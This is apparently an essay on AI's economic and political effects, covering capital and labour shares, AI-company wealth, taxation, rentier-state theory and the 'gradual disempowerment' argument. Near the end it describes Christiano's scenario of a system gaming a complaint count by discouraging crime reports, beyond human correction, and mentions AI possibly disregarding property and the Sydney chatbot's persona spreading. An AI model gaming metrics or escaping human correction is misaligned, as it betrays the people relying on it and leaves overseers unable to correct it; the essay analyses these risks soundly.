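K is the quantity of things machines make, and L is the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so people in this example don't insist on human service. But only K can grow. With L fixed at 1, human work gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so much of what machines make that they spend almost all their money on one another's performances.

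The economist Alex Imas has similarly emphasised services that people value because a human provides them. Korinek and Suh add that societies may choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. In their model, wages could keep growing if there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs".

Trammell still doubts that human work would keep a large share of income. Human performers aren't the only scarce thing. People would also compete for beaches, and governments would compete to have more weapons than their rivals. Some people might always want more of what machines provide, such as extra years of life. Concerts also take time, so if machine-made entertainment were far better, many people wouldn't attend a human concert even for free, much as they would pay not to watch most films. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of national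 output, so these jobs would have to grow enormously to provide a large share of income. If they did, a few stars might take most of the money.

Restrepo goes further and argues that enough compute could make up for any lack of human touch. Few parents would refuse a far better doctor for their sick child just because it was a machine. The argument is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so for a wedding or a football match.

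### Can the capital share really reach 100%?

Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They accept this evidence for the past and use it against Piketty. It can't settle what full automation would do, because the estimates describe machines that needed people to run them.

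Albrecht's better objection is that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers wear and obsolescence and compensates them for waiting. In the first table, with σ at 2 and a unit of capital costing one unit of output, the annual return falls from 33% to 18% as capital per worker grows from 1 to 10, and it never falls below 11%. If investors require a 15% return, they stop when capital per worker reaches about 33, and the capital share settles at 74%. If they require only 10%, they keep adding machines and labour's share falls towards zero.

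Albrecht thinks the required return could be as high as 33%, because AI hardware quickly loses value when something better comes out. That may be too pessimistic about accumulation, since the same progress lets each dollar buy a better machine. But he's right that zero is a special case. A capital share of 74% would still be far above the historical range of 20% to 40% that Trammell and Patel give for developed countries.

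### Plenty and property

Some people would welcome a future in which everyone was rich and a few were vastly richer, because they think inequality matters less than whether the poorest have enough. That is a reasonable position about consumption. If the translator's $40 buys better medicine and housing than it does now, she may not care that somebody owns a moon, and Trammell and Patel don't expect the very rich to bid up the price of ordinary houses around Kansas City.

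The worry about power remains. People with no capital and no saleable skills would depend on transfers that others could stop, and a strike would no longer be much of a threat. Great wealth also buys things that not everyone can have more of, such as influence over laws.

Predictions about who will own everything in 300 years also assume that courts will still recognise today's shares. A share is a claim that a state enforces. A government might tax it away, and a ruler with an obedient army might take it. Growiec and colleagues also mention that AI systems might disregard human property. The prediction that the patient rich will own everything therefore applies to an unusually stable world. Where property is less secure, wealth goes to whoever can enforce a claim to it, which could spread it more widely or concentrate it further.

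### Jobs and pay so far

Labour's share of income is the most direct measure, though many things besides AI affect it. Growiec and colleagues cite a finding by Minniti and others that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. But a modest fall within the historical range wouldn't show that machines no longer required workers.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups on work, looked at jobs instead. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report explains the gap by saying the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".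 In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but in the economy as a whole that share was almost unchanged.

That contrast between industries is the report's best hint that AI is involved. The 1.5 million figure is weaker evidence because it depends on extending an old trend through the pandemic. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap, according to the report.

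Other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) cites one study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and another in which firms that adopted AI employed more people. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found slower real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, especially for the lowest paid, but no detectable effect on employment.

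Luduvice and Pinheiro's own estimate is the most relevant to the formula. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment at about 0.89, which means AI was still slightly more of a complement than a substitute. AI also had a weight of only about 2.4% in production, although the quality-adjusted stock of AI hardware had grown from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. Those data largely predate the AI agents of 2026. They are good evidence that full automation hadn't begun by then, but they don't help much in predicting whether it will.

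### Who owns the AI companies

*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures showing that the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of the country's wealth in mid-2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The poorer half held 2.3%. AI is only one of many things that could have raised the prices of the assets rich people own.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a day after the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that each of the seven founders has over $20 billion, and that employees' equity was worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. The company had about 5,300 employees. Herbst relays a comparison by Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, in which Anthropic's founders and staff together held $433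 billion and the poorest third of American households, some 45 million families, held $432 billion. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, which left the founders and staff with less than the poorest third. The comparison is striking partly because the poorest third own so little.

The listing fits part of Trammell and Patel's argument, that the fastest growth happens while companies are private and most people can't invest. One venture capital firm's $435 million stake was worth around $7 billion after the listing, about 16 times as much. Ordinary investors can now buy shares, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. But the whole offering was only a little over 7% of the company, so small investors' portion was at most about 1.5% of the company. These estimates use Cameron's figures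 of about 980 million shares sold at $83 each, and the $1.5 trillion valuation at the debut from Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, which implies over 13 billion shares at the opening price of $111.50.

All of this wealth depends on expectations. Cameron quotes Oxford professor Gerry Tsoukalas, who said Anthropic now has to grow into a valuation that assumes it "wins at absolutely everything". If it doesn't, many of these fortunes will shrink.

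### Taxes

Governments that tax mainly wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends a two-stage change in what governments tax.

In the first stage, while people remain the main consumers, governments would rely on taxing consumption. In the model, a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth, so it reaches people who live off capital, and it doesn't discourage saving. Taxes on AI services would suit this stage if they applied only to final consumers. In the second stage, AI systems would absorb a growing share of resources without any person consuming anything, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual rate for this tax equals the rate at which people discount the future,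 which economists often put at around 4%.

A consumption tax does little about concentrated ownership. An owner who reinvests nearly everything pays very little tax while he does so, and Trammell and Patel calculate that even if the revenue from a flat consumption tax were shared equally, very few people would eventually own the capital. They therefore favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances.

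Albrecht replies that a capital tax would hurt workers while they still matter to production. Savers who need a certain after-tax return will build fewer machines until the pre-tax return rises enough, and workers earn less when they have fewer machines to work with. The easier it is to replace workers, the more firms cut back on machines when machines become more expensive. This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily during the transition, but it loses its force if wages are already negligible.

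Owners can also move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year, redirecting new investment would take around a decade to give a low-tax country twice as much capital as a high-tax one. If capital earns 100%, it would take a year. The tax would need international agreement, and a country that refused to join might attract so much capital that nobody could pressure it.

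Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that a special tax on AI would raise only modest revenue for now, because AI is still a small part of the capital stock. They also simulated a basic income of about $12,000 a year, funded by taxes on AI and consumption. Low-skilled workers gained, but output fell and investment in AI stopped growing. Jackson and Kanik likewise find that an AI monopoly's profits would at first be too small to compensate the workers it displaced, so the government would also have to tax the workers who gained. Later, a tax on the profits alone would be enough. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI output to become less important again if the income moves from software to hardware.

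### Shared ownership

A government could make more people owners instead of taxing the existing ones. It could buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, or give every citizen a stake, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. They recommend starting before wages fall. If AI replaces workers, the shares should pay well just when people need the money. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will return little, but people will still have jobs.

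Equal public stakes in AI companies would still be small. If all of Anthropic were divided equally among Americans at its $1.5 trillion valuation, each stake would be worth about $4,400. Citizens would also need some protection against selling their stakes early. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate them, because ownership would soon concentrate again.

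Under a windfall clause, a company promises to share any exceptional profits widely. The promise costs nothing unless the company makes such profits. But it is voluntary, so the public would have to rely on the company to keep its word when doing so would be most expensive.

Control of the shares affects power as well as income. A national fund that owned most of the AI industry could pay every citizen generously while giving the government control of all the companies. Giving citizens individual voting shares would spread control more widely, if they used their votes. All of these remedies except the voluntary promise also require a government that is able and willing to make the owners pay for the benefit of people whose work it may no longer need.

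## Political voice when rulers no longer need workers or soldiers

Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about 813,000 people in Britain could vote, and some 23 million could not. By 1928 nearly every adult could, and taxes had more than doubled as a share of national product since 1867. People who held nearly all the power had given much of it away. One explanation is that they needed the people they gave it to. If that is right, AI could remove their reason for sharing:

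1. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed ordinary people's taxes, work, military service and acquiescence.
2. AI could supply substitutes for all four.
3. Rulers would then have less reason to share power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them. Even a dictator needs some popular support, and democracies could not collect taxes or keep order if most people didn't comply voluntarily.

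The claim that AI will give rulers substitutes for their citizens is a prediction. Rulers could get revenue from AI companies, work from AI systems, military force from drones and obedience through surveillance. This would require nearly full automation, because a state that still depended on its nurses and electricians would still have to listen to them. Rulers with less reason to share power might also keep sharing it if something other than need obliges them to.

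### When a revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of how people gain political power when rulers need them. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) divides a country into a rich elite that governs and a poor majority that can't vote but can revolt.

Suppose a country's yearly income is 100, of which the elite gets 60 and the majority 40. A revolt would succeed but permanently destroy 40% of the economy, leaving the majority with the remaining 60. That is more than its current 40, so the threat of revolt is credible and the elite has to offer something. Now suppose automated policing makes any revolt so long and violent that it would destroy 70% of the economy. The majority would be left with 30, less than its current 40, so it is better off not revolting, and the elite can keep its 60.

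Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, gives the general rule. If θ (theta) is the elite's share of income and μ (mu) is the share that a revolt destroys, the majority has 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one. It therefore gains from revolting if:

θ > μ

Full automation would change both sides of this comparison. If the elite came to hold 95 of the 100, the majority would have 5. A revolt that destroyed 70 could still leave the majority with 30, six times what it had before. Extreme inequality therefore makes revolt more tempting, and policing would have to improve enough to outweigh that temptation to prevent one.

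The model might well overstate the threat of revolt, because it assumes that every revolt succeeds. If a revolt had one chance in ten and failed rebels lost everything, the majority could expect only 3 from it (a tenth of 30) and would settle for the 5 it gets without revolting. Owners who could disable their machines remotely might also leave a victorious majority with very little to take over.

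### Why people got votes and not just money

The elite could simply pay the majority whenever it became restless. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why this often wasn't enough.

Suppose that, in the original example, people can organise a revolt only one year in ten, when a slump or a lost war brings them onto the streets. The elite can hand over at most 30 a year, because heavier taxes would drive business underground. It willingly pays the 30 in a year when people can revolt, but it has no reason to pay in the other nine, and everyone knows this. The majority would average 43 a year, compared with 60 after a revolt, so it would revolt despite the payment.

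If the elite gives the majority the vote, the majority can set taxes and collect 70 every year. The majority does better than it would by revolting, and the elite keeps 30 instead of losing everything. The elite can't bind itself to pay later, which economists call a commitment problem, so it gives the majority the power to make it pay. The majority gains a legal right that may outlast its temporary strength.

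Oddly, the model implies that people who could revolt in more than two years out of three would not need the vote, because payments alone would bring their average above 60. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France gave the vote to their less organised workers.

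British history fits the model fairly well. Riots and unrest preceded the reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the reform of 1867. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues studied the 1832 reform as well as Europe and Africa, and found that credible threats of revolution systematically led to democratic reforms.

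Elites probably had other motives for extending the vote. One theory, mentioned in Acemoglu's lectures, is that they profited from an educated workforce. AI would remove that motive too. Another theory is that members of the elite wanted to curb patronage, which was costing them money. That motive doesn't depend on a need for workers, so it could remain after full automation.

The model's prediction about how voters use their power has had mixed success. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not always reduce inequality, although according to the lectures it does raise taxes.

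The elite can also use force, and in the lectures it does so when repression costs less than concessions. Repression has been expensive partly because it takes many police officers, informers and soldiers, and AI could do much of their work. The more the elite owns, the more a poor majority would vote to take from it, and the more willing it is to pay for repression. In this version of the model, democracy arises only at intermediate levels of inequality, because people in very equal societies have little reason to revolt, and the elite in very unequal ones would rather use force than make concessions. An economy in which a few families own nearly everything would be one of the very unequal ones.

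Timing may also work against the majority. Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that people join revolts only after a sharp break in their living standards, and then get used to the new conditions. He calculates that the opportunity for revolt lasts roughly four to nine years. If so, a gradual fall in wages might never provoke a revolt, even if wages ended up as low as they would after a crash.

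### Whom a ruler has to pay

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that Acemoglu and Robinson don't allow for a ruler who buys off some of the poor and ignores the rest. Their alternative, selectorate theory, starts by assuming that rulers want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the whole electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly the voters needed to win.

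Suppose a ruler has $100 billion to spend. He can give it to his backers, or spend it on hospitals, roads and courts worth $20,000 to every resident, including his backers.

| Size of winning coalition | Cash for each backer | Value of public services to each backer | What keeps backers loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $20,000 | Cash |
| 5 million | $20,000 | $20,000 | Either |
| 10 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | Public services |

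A ruler with 1,000 backers has to give them cash, because if he built hospitals instead, he would soon lose his job to a rival who offered cash. If he had 10 million backers, he would have to build hospitals for the same reason. This is true whether he is kind or cruel. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) that public spirit is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy.

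A small coalition is also cheap to keep, because a backer who deserts the ruler may have no place under the next one. If a new ruler needs 1,000 backers and can choose them from 10 million people, a deserter's chance of a permanent place is one in 10,000. The current backers will therefore stay for much less than $100 million each, and the ruler can keep the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a ruler who wanted only to stay in office would choose rigged elections in which everyone can vote, because such elections combine a small coalition with a huge supply of replacements.

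*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer supporters. If a ruler pays 1,000 backers $100 million each, and 900 of them are officers, police chiefs and officials whom AI can replace, he can pay the other 100 as much as before and keep $90 billion. He might also gain some new backers, since whoever supplies and maintains the AI would be very hard to do without. Whether he could also seize power without human helpers is a separate question.

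This argument is weaker in a working democracy, where the size of the coalition depends on how many votes it takes to win, and a retired or unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. But the real coalition can be smaller than the official one. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron in many Indian constituencies could deliver a bloc of votes, so politicians needed to satisfy only the patrons. If most voters came to rely on a few companies' AI assistants for political advice, those companies might gain a similar position.

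### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this kind of reasoning to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies treat ordinary people well because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. A state that relies on income tax gains from good schools, reliable courts and free speech, because educated and free people earn more.

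Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil. Both take a great deal of capital to develop, are controlled by a few companies and governments, and can earn money without most people's work. A rentier state is financed by such a resource rather than by taxes on its people's work, so its government gains little from educating them. Drago and Laine expect states that rely on AI revenue to have the same incentives, which they call the intelligence curse.

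Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries. Parents may well continue to want human teachers, they argue, but nobody with money would have an incentive to pay for schools.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version of selectorate theory shows how such income could change a ruler's calculation. Free speech and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but also help them organise against the government. The government's revenue is:

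revenue = R + N × t × y

People produce more in a free country, so censorship reduces tax revenue. The loss is a smaller share of revenue for a government with other income that doesn't depend on its people, such as oil money or foreign aid. Suppose that 20 million people each produce $20,000 if they are free and $12,000 if they aren't, and pay a quarter of it in tax. If the government has no other income, censorship reduces its revenue from $100 billion to $60 billion, a loss of 40%. If it also has $400 billion from AI, the same censorship reduces its revenue by only 8%. If nobody's work is worth anything, censorship doesn't reduce its revenue at all.

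### What oil did to politics

Rentier states vary in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, both later earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money.

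Eibl and Hertog argue, much as Acemoglu and Robinson do, that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as in Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, because the state could detect most threats early and defeat an uprising with drones. Even if it made concessions, it could withdraw them later.

The statistical evidence on oil is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm products, which take many more workers to produce, did not.

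Ross tested several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands. These governments can also spend more on internal security. Oil can also make a country rich without the education and changes in work that usually help democracy develop. The first two mechanisms would carry over to AI quite easily. The third might not, at least at first, because people in today's rich countries are already educated and organised.

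Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that studies like Ross's had mistaken other differences between countries for the effects of oil. Using data going back to 1800 and controlling for lasting differences between countries, they found no evidence of a curse. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments of developing countries gained control of them. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, nevertheless found no robust long-run effect.

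If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money matters more than the amount. A government that taxed AI companies heavily, or owned them, would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If the companies kept most of the profits, the government would still need other taxpayers, but the companies would need people less.

Some of the best support for the rentier theory comes from countries whose oil began to run out, because it follows the same countries as their income changes. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries after their production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is not encouraging about AI, because AI has no comparable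 peak.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their own theory on data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In countries with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil income or aid worth 10% of national output was followed five years later by a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in political freedoms and similar goods. In countries with large coalitions, it had no significant effect. The evidence is imperfect because general strikes count towards the measures of both unrest and freedom, and because oil was about as harmful when unrest was falling, which the theory doesn't predict.

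Norway is the standard counterexample. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its output, compared with 15% for Syria and, by Ross's figure, 12% for Iran. Yet it remained one of the world's most democratic countries and saved its oil money in a public fund, now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. By the time it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

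This is encouraging for today's democracies, which, like Norway, would have strong institutions before the new income arrived. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. It still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it has never been in the position that Drago and Laine fear. Research on oil also mostly asks whether it keeps autocrats in power, not whether it could turn an established democracy into an autocracy. On the whole, the oil evidence suggests that revenue that doesn't depend on the people tends to help existing autocrats, and does much less damage where strong institutions come first.

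### Soldiers

Rulers may also have needed ordinary people as soldiers. A government that asks millions of men to risk their lives has to offer them something in return, and it can't easily use conscripts against their own families.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to study why mass armies existed. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century because trains could move and supply so many men. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made huge armies less useful. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which many people credit with inventing the nation in arms, was a turning point in army size.

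Their work supports part of the argument about AI by suggesting that technology largely determines how many soldiers a state needs. But it doesn't establish that states gave people the vote because they needed soldiers, and later history is evidence against a simple version of that idea. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the great powers' need for mass armies declined over the following decades, yet the number of democracies grew from the early 1980s. No major democracy took the vote away from young men because it no longer had to draft them.

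This suggests that losing one kind of leverage is not enough to take away people's political voice. It doesn't refute the broader argument, because those states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. AI would be unusual in threatening several kinds of leverage at once.

### Can votes bind rulers who don't need voters?

Many people would reply that democracies don't depend on bargaining power alone. Courts enforce laws, officials obey election results, and most politicians would find it unthinkable to cancel an election even if they could get away with it. Retired people, for example, no longer work or fight, yet democratic governments pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. The example is imperfect because workers also have an interest in pensions, since they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

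Evidence also suggests that a government's need for workers doesn't alone determine how much it shares. Ova cites 2019 figures showing that the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality of market income, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the coefficient was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Ova acknowledges that some of the similarity in market income inequality comes from differences in pensions and employment. But both countries needed their workers, so the difference in redistribution must owe a lot to politics and institutions.

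The American elections of November 2026 let voters use their power against the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of which would restrict data centre construction. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In the congressional elections, the Democrats took both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI decided few races outside some local ones, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and strong AI laws became much more likely. Such laws would still need President Trump's signature.

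These results are clear evidence that people still have a political voice. Small towns stopped some of the richest companies in the world from building, though a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another. More importantly, nearly all the voters lived in households that depended on work, in a country that depended on their work and taxes. We therefore can't infer from these elections whether votes would bind a government that needed neither.

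A model in Acemoglu's lectures gives some reason to doubt that democracy limits a wealthy elite's power. A landowning elite loses its legal privileges when the country becomes a democracy, so it spends more on lobbying, bribery or private force to make up for the loss. In the simplest version, it spends just enough to get its way as often as before. Something similar happened in the American South after the Civil War, where a repressive system of low-paid black labour survived emancipation and the extension of the vote. A small elite is better at this than a large one because each member keeps more of what the spending wins. If AI leaves wealth in fewer hands, the owners may find it easier to outweigh the voters. But democracy does make a difference in the model if its institutions limit what the elite can do with its money.

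AI could also make it cheaper to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policies it will want later. Its best plan is to keep the public almost evenly divided, because it can then win a majority for either side by persuading only a few people. As persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite moves society towards this division faster. Voters in the model constrain the elite less and less, even though they vote freely and their votes are counted honestly. This result is theoretical, and the data-centre votes show that a well-funded industry can still fail to persuade people about their own electricity bills.

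### AI in the hands of governments

The evidence on surveillance is more direct. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected large differences. Governments brought together data collected for other purposes, and laws had gaps and did little to deter misuse. Officials who were supposed to check the systems' output often failed to follow the rules, so those checks did little in practice.

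The study is a warning about safeguards, but it can't show how often they fail. Sania and colleagues chose six systems with enough public documentation to examine and looked for features that help authoritarian practices. They didn't measure whether the systems prevented protests or kept anyone in office. An American police force and a Chinese one use similar tools, but Americans can sue, publish and vote, so the two countries aren't equally unfree.

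*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make autocracies less secure in the long run. The technology crosses borders easily, so even a powerful security service can't fully control it. Automation would also create large numbers of redundant and angry citizens. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a poorer majority likewise has more to gain from revolt. But anger is useful only to people who can act on it together, and Ova argues that personalised media make this harder. People in a city square can all see who else has come, whereas people with separate news feeds may share a grievance without knowing how many others would join them.

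So far, AI has probably helped autocrats more with watching people than with replacing them. A government that can identify every protester but still needs them at work has to be careful about how many it arrests, a restraint that full automation would remove.

Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that an elite could not take back the vote once it had granted it, because new voters form parties that make them hard to exclude again. Those parties have been strong partly because their members could strike, refuse to fight or stop paying taxes. If AI is going to weaken these threats, the commitment problem suggests that people should use them to secure lasting rights while they still work. Limits on political spending and state surveillance would protect people better than a promise of generous payments, because a government that no longer feared its people could stop the payments whenever it liked.

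## How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

People can defend their influence only if they notice they are losing it, and they are less likely to notice or protest a series of small changes, such as an office buying better scheduling software, than a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that such changes could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if AI never improves in sudden jumps and no person or machine sets out to seize power.

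### The argument in six claims

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
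5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use "implicit alignment" to describe the influence people have because they are needed, applying to whole societies a word that normally describes AI systems. In one of their examples, a coffee customer uses explicit control when she boycotts a brand. But farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee in the first place because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone will pay for their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If wages collapsed, as they do in some models of full automation, the customer could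 still boycott the brand, but few companies would care.

Culture depends on people too. A sect that told its members to destroy the seed they needed for planting would not last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls it a great point that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues also give a small example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and defensive and called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mainly because people found it interesting.

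The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on dividends or state payments, while AI systems make most investment decisions | Machines outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable |
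| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche, while AI produces most of what people read and watch | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it turns against them |
| State | Crime falls and services improve, but politicians ask AI what the law is and how to change it | Citizens live under laws they cannot understand, and the state treats them as a nuisance |

The voters who lost their rural hospital were only relatively disempowered, because they were healthier than before. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate absolute disempowerment with cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

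### How sensible decisions add up

The fifth claim is that voters could fail to restrain companies, or newspapers to restrain politicians, because companies also influence voters and politicians also influence newspapers.

The director of a hypothetical haulage company with 300 employees would like to keep her dispatchers, but two rivals let AI set their prices and routes and are taking her customers. If she holds out, all 300 people may lose their jobs, so she gives the dispatchers' work to AI and keeps the drivers. Profits recover. Before long, her AI also negotiates with suppliers, because the suppliers' AI answers in seconds and a human negotiator holds up every deal.

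The law still requires a person to approve each day's schedule, but that person now approves thousands of decisions a day and hasn't found a mistake in a year. The haulage companies, which can now afford a good lobbyist, show parliament these accurate figures. A member of parliament votes to repeal the law because deliveries will become cheaper and the industry pays much of her region's tax.

The director also sponsors the local newspaper, which would otherwise close. Its editor still prints critical stories, but his readers like cheap deliveries and have stopped worrying about who plans them. School-leavers who might have become dispatchers sensibly train for something else. When the next company considers delegating, no law prevents it, the public is used to the idea, and hardly any dispatchers are left to hire.

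Good intentions don't stop this process, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are ten companies. When one delegates, it gains 3, and each of the ten directors loses 1 in influence over how their region works. A selfish director gains 3 and loses 1, so she delegates. If all ten delegate, each gains 3 and loses 10. A public-spirited director would count everyone's losses and refuse if refusing prevented them. But if her customers move to a rival that has delegated, the influence disappears anyway, and she has given up the 3 for nothing. Appeals to conscience therefore wouldn't help, but an agreement binding all ten would.

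Trying to repair one part of the chain can also weaken another. The state could tax the automated companies and pay the former dispatchers generously. The dispatchers would then rely on the state for their income, while the state, like one financed by oil, would rely less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Industries have used money to influence policy and public opinion before. The tobacco industry, as the paper notes, spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, though many governments eventually restricted smoking. Money plausibly tends to bring this kind of influence, but people have overcome similar influence before.

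### Two earlier accounts

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control. He attributed this to trial and error working best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test a thousand messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

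Suppose a police force wants fewer complaints. Preventing a crime takes ten hours, discouraging a victim from reporting one takes two, and each removes one complaint. A system that optimizes only for the count will spend all its time discouraging victims. A human police chief might be tempted as well, but AI could search through far more ways of doing it. People would correct the measure for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Christiano expects that there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

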